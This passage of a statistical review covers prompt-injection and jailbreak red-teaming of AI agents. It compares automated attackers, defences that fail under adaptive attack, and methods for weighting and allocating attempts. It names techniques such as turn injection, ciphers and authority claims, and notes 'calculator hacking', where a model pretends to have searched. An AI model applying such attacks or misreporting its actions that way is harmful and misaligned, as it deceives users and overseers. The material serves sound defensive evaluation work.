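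Refining the seed was less repetitive than Test A. The rewrites introduced 15 techniques that were not in the seed, all within the first 100 attempts. Resending the same text would have achieved little, because Damianakis and Psounis had set Qwen to always choose the most likely next word.

### Is the sweep really more varied?

An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared attackers at equal numbers of successes. They included three other attackers: Climbing the Hill, trained with reinforcement learning; PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance; and AutoDojo, which has a language model improve its attacks against each target.

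| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques in all successes | Average techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, refining the seed | 601 | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| AutoPI, sweeping the taxonomy | 529 | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| Climbing the Hill | 100 | 87.4% | 21 | 16.5 |
| PIMiner | 100 | 65.4% | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoDojo | 99 for each place it can plant text, plus 5 | 62.2%, without the office scenarios | 21 | 18.9 |

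The sweep still leads when each attacker has 98 successes, though its lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5. The success rates in the table reflect unequal effort, and AutoDojo's rate leaves out the hardest scenarios. One PIMiner attempt uses about 24 times as much computing as one AutoPI attempt, and both PIMiner and Climbing the Hill had preparation that AutoPI did not.

These counts could be circular, because AutoPI writes its attacks from PIAtlas's definitions and the score counts PIAtlas's categories. The sweep could look varied only because it works through the list used to grade it. Damianakis and Psounis reply that the labels don't depend on which technique an attack was meant to use. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful text without being given its source or intended technique. Of the 132 labelled successes that the sweep itself produced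 on Qwen, only 97 were labelled with the intended sub-technique.

They also compared the texts with embeddings, which do not use the taxonomy. For 98 successes from each attacker, the sweep and PIMiner both had a Vendi score of 9.7 with one embedding model, and the refined seed had 8.0. With another embedding model, PIMiner scored highest at 13.9, and the sweep and the refined seed both scored between 10.6 and 11.8. When they left out the scenarios that the unaltered seed had broken, the sweep scored highest with both models.

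These checks make it unlikely that the sweep's variety is only an effect of labelling. They don't establish the size of its advantage, which depends on the measure. Techniques missing from the taxonomy also aren't counted, which could put the other attackers at a disadvantage.

### When the starting attack is weak

AgentDojo's designers wrote the seed for that benchmark, which gave refinement a good start there. Damianakis and Psounis also tried the seed on IPI Arena, a benchmark with 41 scenarios, where it broke none. With up to 529 attempts, refining the seed broke 12 scenarios and the sweep broke 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The sweep also had fewer real attempts, because the model that writes AutoPI's attacks declined to write them for some goals. Still, refinement's large advantage on AgentDojo had disappeared. Refining a single attack may gain a tester little if that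 attack does not already work.

Too few attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust model Damianakis and Psounis tested, to rank the strategies. The unaltered seed succeeded in four of 97 scenarios. Refinement and the sweep each succeeded in six, and together they succeeded in seven. The 20% to 50% higher success rate they report for AutoPI over the other attackers is a difference of one or two scenarios (six against five or four). The 95% interval for six out of 97 is about 2% to 13% (own calculation).

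The sweep's six successes showed nine techniques, and the refined seed's successes showed five. The sweep also showed more techniques on Qwen, but one more successful text can add several techniques. Damianakis and Psounis did not attack the strongest current models because hundreds of attempts per scenario with four attackers would have exceeded their budget.

### Counting weaknesses instead of broken scenarios

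He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested ASPIRE, a system that chooses its own goals. It examines an agent's tools, maps the routes by which planted text could lead to a harmful action, and updates the map after every test. Its Explore component looks for harms it has not yet caused and routes it has not yet tried. Its Exploit component repairs attacks that nearly worked and extends those that worked.

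He and colleagues ran the system with each component alone and with both. The target was an agent built on Gemini 3.7 Flash:

| Components in use | Successful tests | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

If the two single-component runs made the same number of tests, Exploit had nearly four times as many successes per vulnerability as Explore (own calculation). Exploit mostly succeeded in ways that had already worked.

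Exploit's count was low partly because, when it ran alone, it could use only the candidate attacks that ASPIRE had drafted before testing began. Each component normally proposes up to eight tests in each of eight rounds, so if that quota stayed the same, the combined run could run twice as many tests as either component alone. That would help explain why the combined run found the most vulnerabilities, but not why it had the highest success rate.

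These success rates are shares of tests, while AutoPI's are shares of scenarios. ASPIRE can also raise its rate by choosing easier goals. Three other attackers succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests against the same kind of agent, but their goals and the agent's user tasks were fixed, whereas ASPIRE wrote both the user's request and the attack. The rates of 0.7% and 52.4% are therefore not comparable by the standard that Chouldechova and colleagues set.

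ASPIRE also measures a different kind of variety. It defines a vulnerability as a combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and the place where the attacker plants the text. Its 96 vulnerabilities involved 43 consequences but only six methods, so they do not count as 96 attack types in the terms used for Tests A and B. ASPIRE mainly found new harms and new places to plant the text, while AutoPI kept the goals fixed and found new techniques.

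Counting vulnerabilities can change which defence looks best. On AgentDojo, a detector called PI-Guard reduced ASPIRE's success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%. MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's task hidden to see which actions it would take anyway, reduced it only to 51.0%. ASPIRE's success rate was also lower against PI-Guard on a second benchmark. But across both benchmarks, MELON left 78 distinct vulnerabilities and PI-Guard left 84, so a developer who wanted to remove as many weaknesses as possible might choose MELON. All six injection methods still worked against both defences.

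AutoPI and ASPIRE therefore provide similar but limited evidence about variety and persistence. Their own developers ran the experiments, mainly against a single model that was fairly easy to break. In both, the persistent attacker also learned from its failures. Neither experiment compared Test B's design with Test A's, in which the team chooses 1,000 attacks of one type in advance.

### Why a restricted attacker can do better

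A general attacker may not test each of its techniques thoroughly. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A general adaptive attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios at 150 attempts. An attacker restricted to turn injection, which makes planted text look like part of the conversation's structure, succeeded in 64%.

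A general attacker can use turn injection too, so with unlimited attempts and a good search it should do at least as well as the restricted one. But when it has only 150 attempts, each one that uses another method leaves one fewer for turn injection. Suppose turn injection works on 2% of attempts in some scenario and nothing else works. An attacker who uses it 150 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker who uses it in one attempt in ten, or 15 times, has a 26% chance (own calculations).

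Shifting effort towards whatever has worked so far may not solve the problem. In this example, there is about a 75% chance that all 15 attempts with turn injection would fail, and the attacker might then abandon the only technique that could succeed.

Part of the gap could also come from selection. If Google tested many restricted attackers and Damianakis and Psounis picked the most successful one, luck may have made its lead look larger than it is.

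If the gap is real, the 60% figure overstates how robust the model is. Damianakis and Psounis explain why with a simple inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a model survives the best attacker restricted to class c. A test that covers only a set S of the classes can measure the lowest R_c within S. The lowest value over all classes must be the same or lower:

min over S of R_c ≥ min over all classes of R_c

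The inequality assumes the best possible attacker for each class. In practice, an attacker can include a class but try it too few times to find the weakness. Test B guards against this by making 50 attempts with every class, regardless of how the first few turn out. But it stops at 50 even when a class looks promising, so it may also miss an attack that usually needs hundreds of attempts.

### Defences that had passed earlier tests

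A defence can do well against a fixed set of attacks and fail when the attacker changes them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Once the attackers adapted to the defence, their success rate was above 90% against most of the 12, and at least 95% against some, including MELON.

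More attempts with the original attacks would still not have tested new ones, so the difference between near zero and 90% doesn't mean that the original tests were too small. It also doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because an adaptive attacker usually makes many attempts as well as changing the attack, and either could account for part of the increase. Separating the two effects would require a second attacker that makes the same number of attempts but can't change technique.

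Adapting an attack does not always help. In tests on Gemini 2.0, adaptive attacks raised the success rate against defences in 16 of 24 cases, SecurityWeek reports. Google DeepMind (2025) built an automated system to probe Gemini continually, because searching for weaknesses by hand is slow and inefficient.

Damianakis and Psounis also ran a test without adaptation. They took one successful attack from each scenario that AutoPI had broken and sent it once more, unchanged, with a defence in place around the same model. Across 351 scenarios, 7.7% of the attacks worked against a defence called Progent, 2.6% against DRIFT and 8.3% against ROPE. Damianakis and Psounis call these figures lower bounds on the defended model's failure rate, because AutoPI could not adapt its attacks to the defences.

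### Why trained attackers lose variety

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train attacker models, rewarding them when an attack succeeds. If the reward depends only on success, training favors the techniques that work most often, and the attacker may stop using others even if they exploit different weaknesses.

A small advantage is enough to cause this. Suppose an attacker starts out using two techniques equally often, and one succeeds on 30% of attempts and the other on 20%. After each round, it divides its next attempts in proportion to each technique's successes. After ten rounds, it uses the better technique 98% of the time. Its success rate has risen only from 25% to just under 30%, but it has almost stopped testing the other weakness (own calculations). Real training is more complicated, but the same feedback can occur.

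Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how the variety of attacks changes during training. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a smaller Microsoft model. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each goal, and training made it more likely to produce the ones that did better than the group's average. Tava also retrained the target to refuse attacks that had worked.

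To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 goals and calculated the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal. After 24 updates to the attacker, this distance had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of its starting value in three runs. The share of goals on which the first attack succeeded had risen from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Tava measured success against the original target, so changes in the target's defences did not affect the comparison.

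Some of the loss in variety may be due to length. The attacks grew longer in all three runs, and embeddings tend to place longer attacks closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, 68% to 72% of the original distance remained, which is a smaller but still substantial loss.

In two of the runs, variety first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before falling below where it started. A tester who checked only after the first two updates could have concluded that training was making those attackers more varied.

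The successful attacks also changed during training. Requests framed as fiction or as hypothetical questions made up none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes, 14% of successes early in training, and 63% near the end. This share varied between runs. At the last update, it was 79% in one run and 32% in another, where three other families of attack accounted for 17% to 30% each. The distance between attacks had fallen by nearly the same proportion in both runs, so an attacker's texts can become more similar while it still uses several techniques.

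Tava's experiment cannot show that the reward for success caused the loss of variety, because it had no comparison run with a different reward or with a target kept fixed throughout training. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing some of the results, which makes the published intervals too optimistic. The finding does agree with an earlier study by Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, *Learning to attack and defend* (2026), which reported a loss of variety when attacker and defender trained together.

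Similar patterns appear in other automated attackers. Wallace and colleagues (2026) describe GPT-Red, which OpenAI trains by setting an attacking model against a defending one. Damianakis and Psounis report that GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender, and that OpenAI requires it not to collapse into one style of attack. Climbing the Hill was the most successful attacker in their own comparison, but more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority, so its high success rate revealed little about attacks that don't use such a claim.

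However, an attacker that causes fewer kinds of harm does not always succeed more often. He and colleagues also ran ASPIRE with a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, writing the attacks. Its successes fell into fewer kinds of harm than those of Gemini 3.7 Flash. It succeeded in 42.3% of tests on one benchmark, compared with 37.8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but in only 26.5% on AgentDojo, compared with 52.4%.

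The loss of variety can also affect the next model, because developers train models on the attacks that red-teamers find. Damianakis and Psounis cite *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), in which training a model on additional generated attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also report that Anthropic trained early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise instructions hidden in tool results, and found that these versions had become more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user pasted. A test that only repeated the attacks used in training could have missed both changes.

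## How should results from several attack types be combined, and the testing effort divided?

A test that covers several attack types gives a success rate for each, and the right way to combine them depends on which attacker the tester has in mind. Suppose a model faces four types, with these invented figures:

| Attack type | Success rate per attempt | Share of real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.1% | 70% |
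| Fiction | 0.5% | 20% |
| Translation | 2% | 8% |
| Cipher | 30% | 2% |

Weighting each rate by its share of real attacks gives 0.93%. The plain average of the four rates is 8.15%, and the highest is 30%. An attacker who tries each type once has a 31.8% chance of at least one success, if the outcomes are independent (own calculations).

An operator who wants to predict how many of today's attacks will succeed needs the weighted rate. Ciphers make up 2% of those attacks but about 65% of the successes, so blocking them would cut the rate from 0.93% to 0.33% (own calculations).

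The plain average suits a developer who runs the same suite on every version of a model. It describes only an attacker who picks a type at random, and it changes whenever somebody adds a type to the list. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) with eight attack methods and three models, the mean success rate under one scoring procedure fell from 20.0% to 17.9% when the average also included requests sent without any attack.

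The 30% rate applies to attackers who already know what works, and the 31.8% rate to attackers who don't know but can try four times. Chouldechova and colleagues call the second kind of score "Top-1", because a goal counts as reached if at least one variant of the attack works.

In this example, independence hardly matters, since the any-type rate must lie between 30% and 32.6%, the sum of the four rates. It matters much more when several types work well. Four types that each reach 30% of goals will together reach 30% if they all succeed on the same goals, and 76% if they are independent (own calculation). Because the separate success rates don't determine the any-type rate, testers should try every type on the same set of goals and count how many goals at least one type reached.

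### How precise is the weighted rate?

If type j has weight wⱼ and produces xⱼ successes in mⱼ attempts, the estimate of the weighted rate is

w₁x₁/m₁ + w₂x₂/m₂ + … + w_T x_T/m_T

for T types. Statisticians call this a stratified estimator, with each attack type as a stratum. If the attempts are independent within each type, its variance is

w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/m₁ + … + w_T²p_T(1 − p_T)/m_T

With 250 attempts of each type in the table, the standard error is 0.19 percentage points. If 1,000 attacks were drawn at random from the real mix, it would be 0.30 points (own calculations). A random draw would include only about 20 cipher attacks, and the estimate would vary widely depending on their exact number and outcomes.

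This formula, like the usual margin of error, breaks down for an attack type with no successes, because testers have to put observed rates into it. The persona attack has a 78% chance of never working in 250 attempts, and the 95% upper bound on its success rate would then be 1.2%. Persona attacks make up 70% of the mix, so a success rate at that bound would add 0.83 percentage points to the combined estimate, almost as much as the whole weighted rate (own calculations). A cautious tester can calculate an upper limit for each type, correct the limits for the number of types, and take their weighted sum.

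The variance formula also treats the four types as the complete list. If they are a sample from a wider population of types, the correlation within types (ρ) adds to the uncertainty.

### An interval for the worst type

Luck can inflate the highest observed rate. If all 20 types in Test B had a true success rate of 5%, the highest of the 20 observed rates would average about 11% (own calculation).

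If testers don't retest the attack type with the highest measured success rate on new goals, they need to correct its confidence interval for the number of types compared. Suppose the cipher attack succeeds 75 times in 250. An ordinary 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from about 25% to 36%. To have 95% confidence that all four types' intervals contain their true rates, testers can allow each interval a 1.25% chance of error instead of 5%. This widens the cipher interval to between 23% and 38% (own calculations).

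The interval for the worst type then runs from the highest of the four lower limits to the highest of the four upper limits. The upper end may come from a type that has never worked. If the testers had tried translation only five times and failed each time, its corrected upper limit would be 56% (own calculation), and they could not rule out that translation was the worst type.

### What to do with thinly tested types

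Partial pooling, which moves a type's estimate toward the average of the others, is a way to get more from five attempts. *DIAG* (2026), a paper on choosing maths problems to train models on, gives a simple version based on the beta-binomial model. With x successes in m attempts and an overall rate of p̄, the pooled estimate is

(x + κp̄) / (m + κ)

The constant κ acts like κ extra attempts that succeeded at the average rate. In the beta-binomial model, κ equals (1 − ρ)/ρ, so it is 9 when ρ is 0.1.

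Suppose the overall rate is 1% and the cipher attack works twice in five attempts. Its observed rate is 40%, and its pooled estimate is 15%. After 75 successes in 250 attempts, the pooled estimate is 29%, because the type's own results now outweigh the nine extra attempts. If the tester had instead assumed a ρ of 0.01, κ would be 99 and the pooled estimates would be 2.9% after five attempts, low enough to hide the most dangerous type on the list, and 22% after 250 (own calculations).

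Pooling can hide a dangerous attack type even with a reasonable κ. A cipher attack that works 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, and if it did, the pooled estimate with κ at 9 would be 0.6% (own calculations). That is better than an estimate of zero, but a reader who saw only this figure would have no reason to look further.

Medical statisticians have studied this trade-off in trials that report a drug's effect separately for many groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) simulated such trials. Every pooling method tested had a lower average squared error than separate estimates, and pooling also better identified a group that the drug did not help. Models that pooled across all the groups at once tended to have the smallest errors, but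 they had slightly more bias and their intervals missed the true effect more often.

These methods assume that, before seeing the data, there is no reason to expect a larger effect in one group than in another. Wolbers and colleagues leave a group out of the pooling when there is such a reason, for instance when a biomarker is directly linked to the drug's target. Likewise, a developer who knows that safety training never covered ciphers should estimate the failure rate for cipher attacks separately. When nobody knows which attack type will stand out, a prior with a sharp peak and heavy tails helps because it pulls most estimates strongly toward the average but lets a few stay far from it if the data support that.

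Pooling can pull the estimate for each attack type toward a prediction specific to that type instead of the overall average. Fogliato and Akpinar (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, estimate a model's accuracy on each topic by balancing its observed accuracy on that topic against a prediction based on its results on other topics. Their estimates were consistently more precise than either figure alone. For attacks, the prediction could be based on the technique the attack type uses or on its past results against an earlier model.

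Luettgau and colleagues argue that a multilevel model needs no separate correction for comparing many attack types, because it estimates all their rates together. This pooling moves extreme rates produced by chance toward the average. But how far they should move depends on the assumed distribution of rates, and five or ten types are too few to check that distribution. Testers can guard against a bad assumption by reporting the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

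### Where the weights come from

Testers can weight each attack type using logs of past attacks or expert judgement. If they instead divide all successes by all attempts, types with more prompts count for more, so whoever wrote the test suite has in effect set the weights.

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, measured the effect of such accidental weights on four sets of attacks from Garak, an open-source tool for probing models. They grouped similar prompts using embeddings and weighted every group equally. On one set, this lowered the success rate against the small model Mamba from 31% to about 25%, or to 20% when people did the grouping, but raised the rate against another small model from 21% to 24%. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Weighting groups equally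 is still a choice, and it may not reflect real attacks any better than the original weights did.

Wrong weights can easily cause more error than too few attempts. In the table, moving one percentage point of the mix from persona attacks to ciphers raises the weighted rate by 0.30 percentage points, which is more than the standard error of a 1,000-attempt test. Attackers can also change the mix. If they learned that ciphers work, and ciphers rose from 2% to 20% of the mix by replacing persona attacks, the weighted rate would rise from 0.93% to 6.3% without any change in the model (own calculations). Publishing each type's rate lets readers apply their own weights if the mix changes.

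These weights are shares of attacks, and most messages are not attacks. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, and nothing else caused failures, a rate of 0.93% would mean about nine failures per million messages (own calculation). *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a tested failure rate directly by the number of queries. One of its models, Gemma, failed to refuse in 14.14% of responses to the 90 test prompts. A million queries would produce about 141,000 such responses by that method (own calculation), but only if users' queries resembled the test prompts.

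### Do test prompts resemble real traffic?

Kaur found a gap between benchmark prompts and 9,089 real user queries both when comparing embeddings and when comparing shared wording. The two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, were also about as far from each other as from the queries, so agreement between them would not show that either represents real use.

But the items in any specialised collection will resemble each other more than they resemble general conversation, and a difference in wording doesn't show how much the failure rates differ. The queries were also ordinary chats, so the comparison covers most traffic but not deliberate attacks.

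### Replaying real conversations

A developer with access to past conversations can avoid choosing weights. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI samples conversations that users had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. An automated judge then counts how many responses contain each kind of misbehaviour. Requests appear in the sample roughly in proportion to how often users make them, so the share of responses containing each kind of misbehaviour is already a weighted rate.

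The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across that model and two earlier ones, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

They also compared replay with one of OpenAI's existing tests, which uses real prompts that had caused failures before. When a failure's frequency changed by at least half between models, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing test. A collection of past failures may therefore be useful for finding weaknesses but a poor guide to how often failures will occur.

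For GPT-5.4, however, replay did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay had the smaller error in 11 of 20 categories, and in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

Replay's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment, which removed any difference in traffic. Most of the largest errors remained, so those came from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect simulation, changes in traffic would have made the predictions wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5.

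Outsiders can try the same thing with public conversations. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, but were good enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

Replay is less suited to estimating the risk from attackers. The conversations come from people who were responding to the previous model, and an attacker will adapt to the new one. The data also exclude business customers, developers using OpenAI's programming interface, and conversations with attached files, which might well contain planted instructions. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million (own calculation). Replay can supply the weights for ordinary traffic, but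 testers still need deliberate attacks to measure failure rates on rare and hostile inputs.

### How many attempts should each type get?

Adding a type often costs much more than adding an attempt, because somebody has to learn the technique and write working examples. Let C be the cost of a new type and c the cost of an attempt. With T types and m attempts of each, the whole test costs T(C + cm). If the types are a random sample from a wider population, the variance of their average success rate is

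p̄(1 − p̄) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / T

For a fixed budget, T is the budget divided by C + cm. The variance is therefore proportional to

(C + cm) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = Cρ + c(1 − ρ) + cρm + C(1 − ρ)/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If adding a new type takes as much effort as 100 attempts and ρ is 0.1, the best number of attempts per type is √(100 × 9), or 30. This rises to about 99 if ρ is 0.01 and falls to about 15 if ρ is 0.3. If adding a type takes only as much effort as ten attempts and ρ is 0.1, the best number is between nine and ten (own calculations).

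If adding a new attack type takes as much effort as 100 attempts, Test B takes as much effort as 3,000 attempts. The same effort would cover 23 types with 30 attempts each, which would raise the effective sample size only from 169 to 177. Using a single type, as in Test A, would allow 2,900 attempts but give an effective sample size of 10 (own calculations). The exact number of attempts per type matters little as long as there are plenty of types. Anything from ten to 100 attempts per type gives at least three-quarters of the best possible effective sample size.

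A team that expects no successes should make somewhat more attempts per type, because 30 attempts will usually miss a type that works 2% of the time. Under the beta-binomial model with ρ at 0.1, if no attempts succeed, 23 types with 30 attempts each give an upper bound of 0.96%, while Test B's bound is 0.86%. The lowest bound for the same total number of attempts comes from about 70 attempts per type (own calculations). This result depends on the assumed Beta distribution.

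### Giving some types more attempts than others

So far every type has had the same number of attempts. If the list of types is fixed and the aim is a weighted rate, testers can do better by making more attempts where the weight is large and the outcome hard to predict. The best division, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, makes mⱼ proportional to

wⱼ × √[pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

If attempts of different types have different costs, testers also divide this by the square root of the cost per attempt. For the four types in the opening table, 1,000 attempts could be divided as follows (own calculations):

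| Attack type | Equal | Same as real attacks | Neyman, for the weighted rate | Neyman, for the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 250 | 700 | 391 | 45 |
| Fiction | 250 | 200 | 249 | 101 |
| Translation | 250 | 80 | 198 | 200 |
| Cipher | 250 | 20 | 162 | 654 |
| Standard error of the weighted rate, in percentage points | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

Neyman allocation is only slightly better than an equal split here. Choosing the wrong target makes a much bigger difference, because dividing the tests to best estimate the plain average doubles the error in the weighted rate.

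Neyman's rule also requires the success rates that the test is supposed to find. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes a pilot in which testers try each item a few times to estimate how much its outcomes vary. They then divide the remaining attempts accordingly. When failures are rare, the pilot can miss them, and the attempts may then be divided badly. If the pilot makes ten attempts with each of the four types, there is about a 75% chance that only ciphers succeed. The rule would then assign all 960 remaining attempts to ciphers, and the final estimate would be about 0.6% instead of 0.93% (own calculations).

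Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, simulated five groups of inputs with error rates from 2% to 35%. Depending on the budget, a two-stage pilot method had a squared error between 3.8 and 38 times that of the ideal allocation. An equal split's squared error was never more than 1.5 times that of the ideal allocation. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a similar result by Cai and Rafi (2024), who showed that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split.

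Morikawa and colleagues propose a method that updates the allocation after every attempt. For each group, it keeps a range of plausible variances and draws one at random. It then makes the next attempt in the group where the drawn variance implies the largest improvement. A group with few attempts has a wide range, so the method will sometimes draw a high value for it and make another attempt there. In the same simulations, the squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal.

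Testers can also use another model to estimate the missing rates. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use a weaker model to guess which questions will be hard for a stronger one. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, this saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget. Each group's guessed standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and they add a constant of 0.75 to it. Relative to its size, a group therefore never gets more than about 1.7 times as many attempts as another (own calculation), which limits the harm from a bad guess.

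All these methods are designed to estimate the average, and Morikawa and colleagues warn that they can leave too few attempts for a small group that matters for safety. If ciphers made up only 0.1% of attacks, Neyman allocation would give them about nine of the 1,000 attempts (own calculation), far too few to measure the success rate of the worst type. Morikawa and colleagues recommend setting a minimum number of attempts for every group and deciding before the test which groups to report separately.

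### When attempts follow success

Red-teamers usually concentrate on the attacks that work, which helps them find failures but inflates the raw success rate. Suppose an attacker spends 700 of 1,000 attempts on ciphers and 100 on each of the other types. About 21% of attempts will succeed, although the weighted rate is still 0.93% (own calculation). Even the Neyman allocation in the table would give a raw success rate of 5.4%.

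Reweighting removes this distortion. Testers calculate each type's success rate separately, then combine the rates using the real shares, as the stratified estimator does. More generally, they can divide each result by the probability that the test would include it, which is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Liu and colleagues found that weighting each item separately can be unstable. If the model fails on an item that had a very small chance of selection, that one result can dominate the estimate. They avoid the problem by giving all items in a group the same chance of selection.

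Steering can also bias the measured success rate within a type. If an attack works half the time and a tester makes a second attempt only if the first succeeds, the observed rate will be 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, for an average of 37.5%. The average is too low because the tester makes further attempts after a lucky start, which can correct it, but stops after an unlucky one. The bias shrinks as every type gets more attempts, and Morikawa and colleagues prove that their adaptive estimate converges on the true average. A simpler remedy is to explore freely first, then make a fixed number of new attempts with each type and calculate the rates from those alone.

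Williams and colleagues suggest extending replay with deliberate oversampling, which can make very rare failures measurable. If a filter that takes little compute could select 0.1% of conversations and still include every case of the failure that occurs once in 10 million, the failure rate among the selected conversations would be one in 10,000. Replaying 100,000 of them would produce about ten failures, and multiplying the observed rate by 0.1% would recover the rate of one in 10 million (own calculation). The filter would have to search 100 million conversations to find those 100,000, and the estimate would leave out any failure that it missed.

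Reweighting requires knowing how likely each attack was to be selected. A human red-teamer who follows hunches leaves no record of those probabilities, so no formula can turn their successful attacks into a failure rate.

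## How much failure lies in attack types nobody has tried?

The estimates so far cover only the attack types that someone has listed. Attackers may also use types that no tester has thought of, and testers can't measure the success rates of those. But the attacks that succeeded give some information about the ones still missing. If a tester keeps finding new kinds of successful attack, there are probably more to find.

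Ecologists call this the unseen-species problem. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a second expedition would find. Corbet had caught 118 species once and 74 twice, according to *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015). Eriksson (2026) points out in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* that the answer depends on how long the second expedition lasts. If it catches a single butterfly, the question is how likely that butterfly is to belong to a new species, and if it never ends, the question becomes how many species exist.

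### The chance that the next attempt finds something new

Imagine that red-teamers attack a model in whatever way they like, make n attempts, and sort the successes into kinds afterwards. Pick any attempt and ask whether it would have been a discovery if it had come last. It would have been if it succeeded and no other attempt succeeded in the same way, which means that its kind appears exactly once in the results. If f₁ kinds appear exactly once, this is true of f₁ of the n attempts. When the order is random, any attempt could have come last, so

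chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind ≈ f₁/n

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates a probability that statisticians call the missing mass. The estimate is very slightly too high on average, because each attempt is compared with n − 1 others instead of n.

Suppose 2,000 attempts produce 60 successes of 14 kinds. Six kinds appear once, three appear twice, and the other five account for the remaining 48 successes. The next attempt has about a 3% chance of succeeding and a 0.3% chance of revealing a new kind of failure, so about one success in ten would be of a new kind (own calculations).

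Six is a small number to base an estimate on. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds for any distribution of kinds, but with 2,000 attempts it is 11 percentage points either way, which is far too loose when successes are rare. A common approximation for the standard error, √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, gives 0.17 percentage points, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to just over 0.6% (own calculations). Other estimators are modestly more accurate. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a search algorithm to find estimators suited to each sample, which reduced the mean squared error to about 80% of Good-Turing's.

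A second tester might also have 60 successes in 2,000 attempts, but all of one kind. The success rate is again 3%, but the Good-Turing estimate is zero. The true value could be higher, because other kinds could make up 4.9% of successes and still have a 5% chance of not appearing among the 60 (own calculation). Even so, a single fix might remove nearly every failure that this tester's method can find, whereas the first model needs at least 14 fixes and would probably still have weaknesses. The comparison is fair only if both testers tried a similar range of attacks. If the second tester used only one attack type, the zero is not evidence about the others.

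### How many kinds remain

Chao's formula, from 1984, estimates a lower bound on the number of unseen kinds:

f₁² / (2f₂)

In the example this is 36/6, or 6, so there are probably at least six kinds remaining and at least 20 in total (own calculation). The formula can be derived from λ, the expected number of times that a given kind appears in the test. A rare kind has a probability of about e^(−λ) of not appearing, λe^(−λ) of appearing once and λ²e^(−λ)/2 of appearing twice. Summing each probability over all kinds gives the expected numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the first of these numbers is at least the square of the second divided by twice the third. The two sides are equal if every kind is equally common. If some unseen kinds are much rarer than the rest, the true number of unseen kinds can be far higher than the bound.

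The Good-Toulmin formula forecasts how many new kinds a further test would find. If the further test has t times as many attempts as the first, the forecast is

t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …

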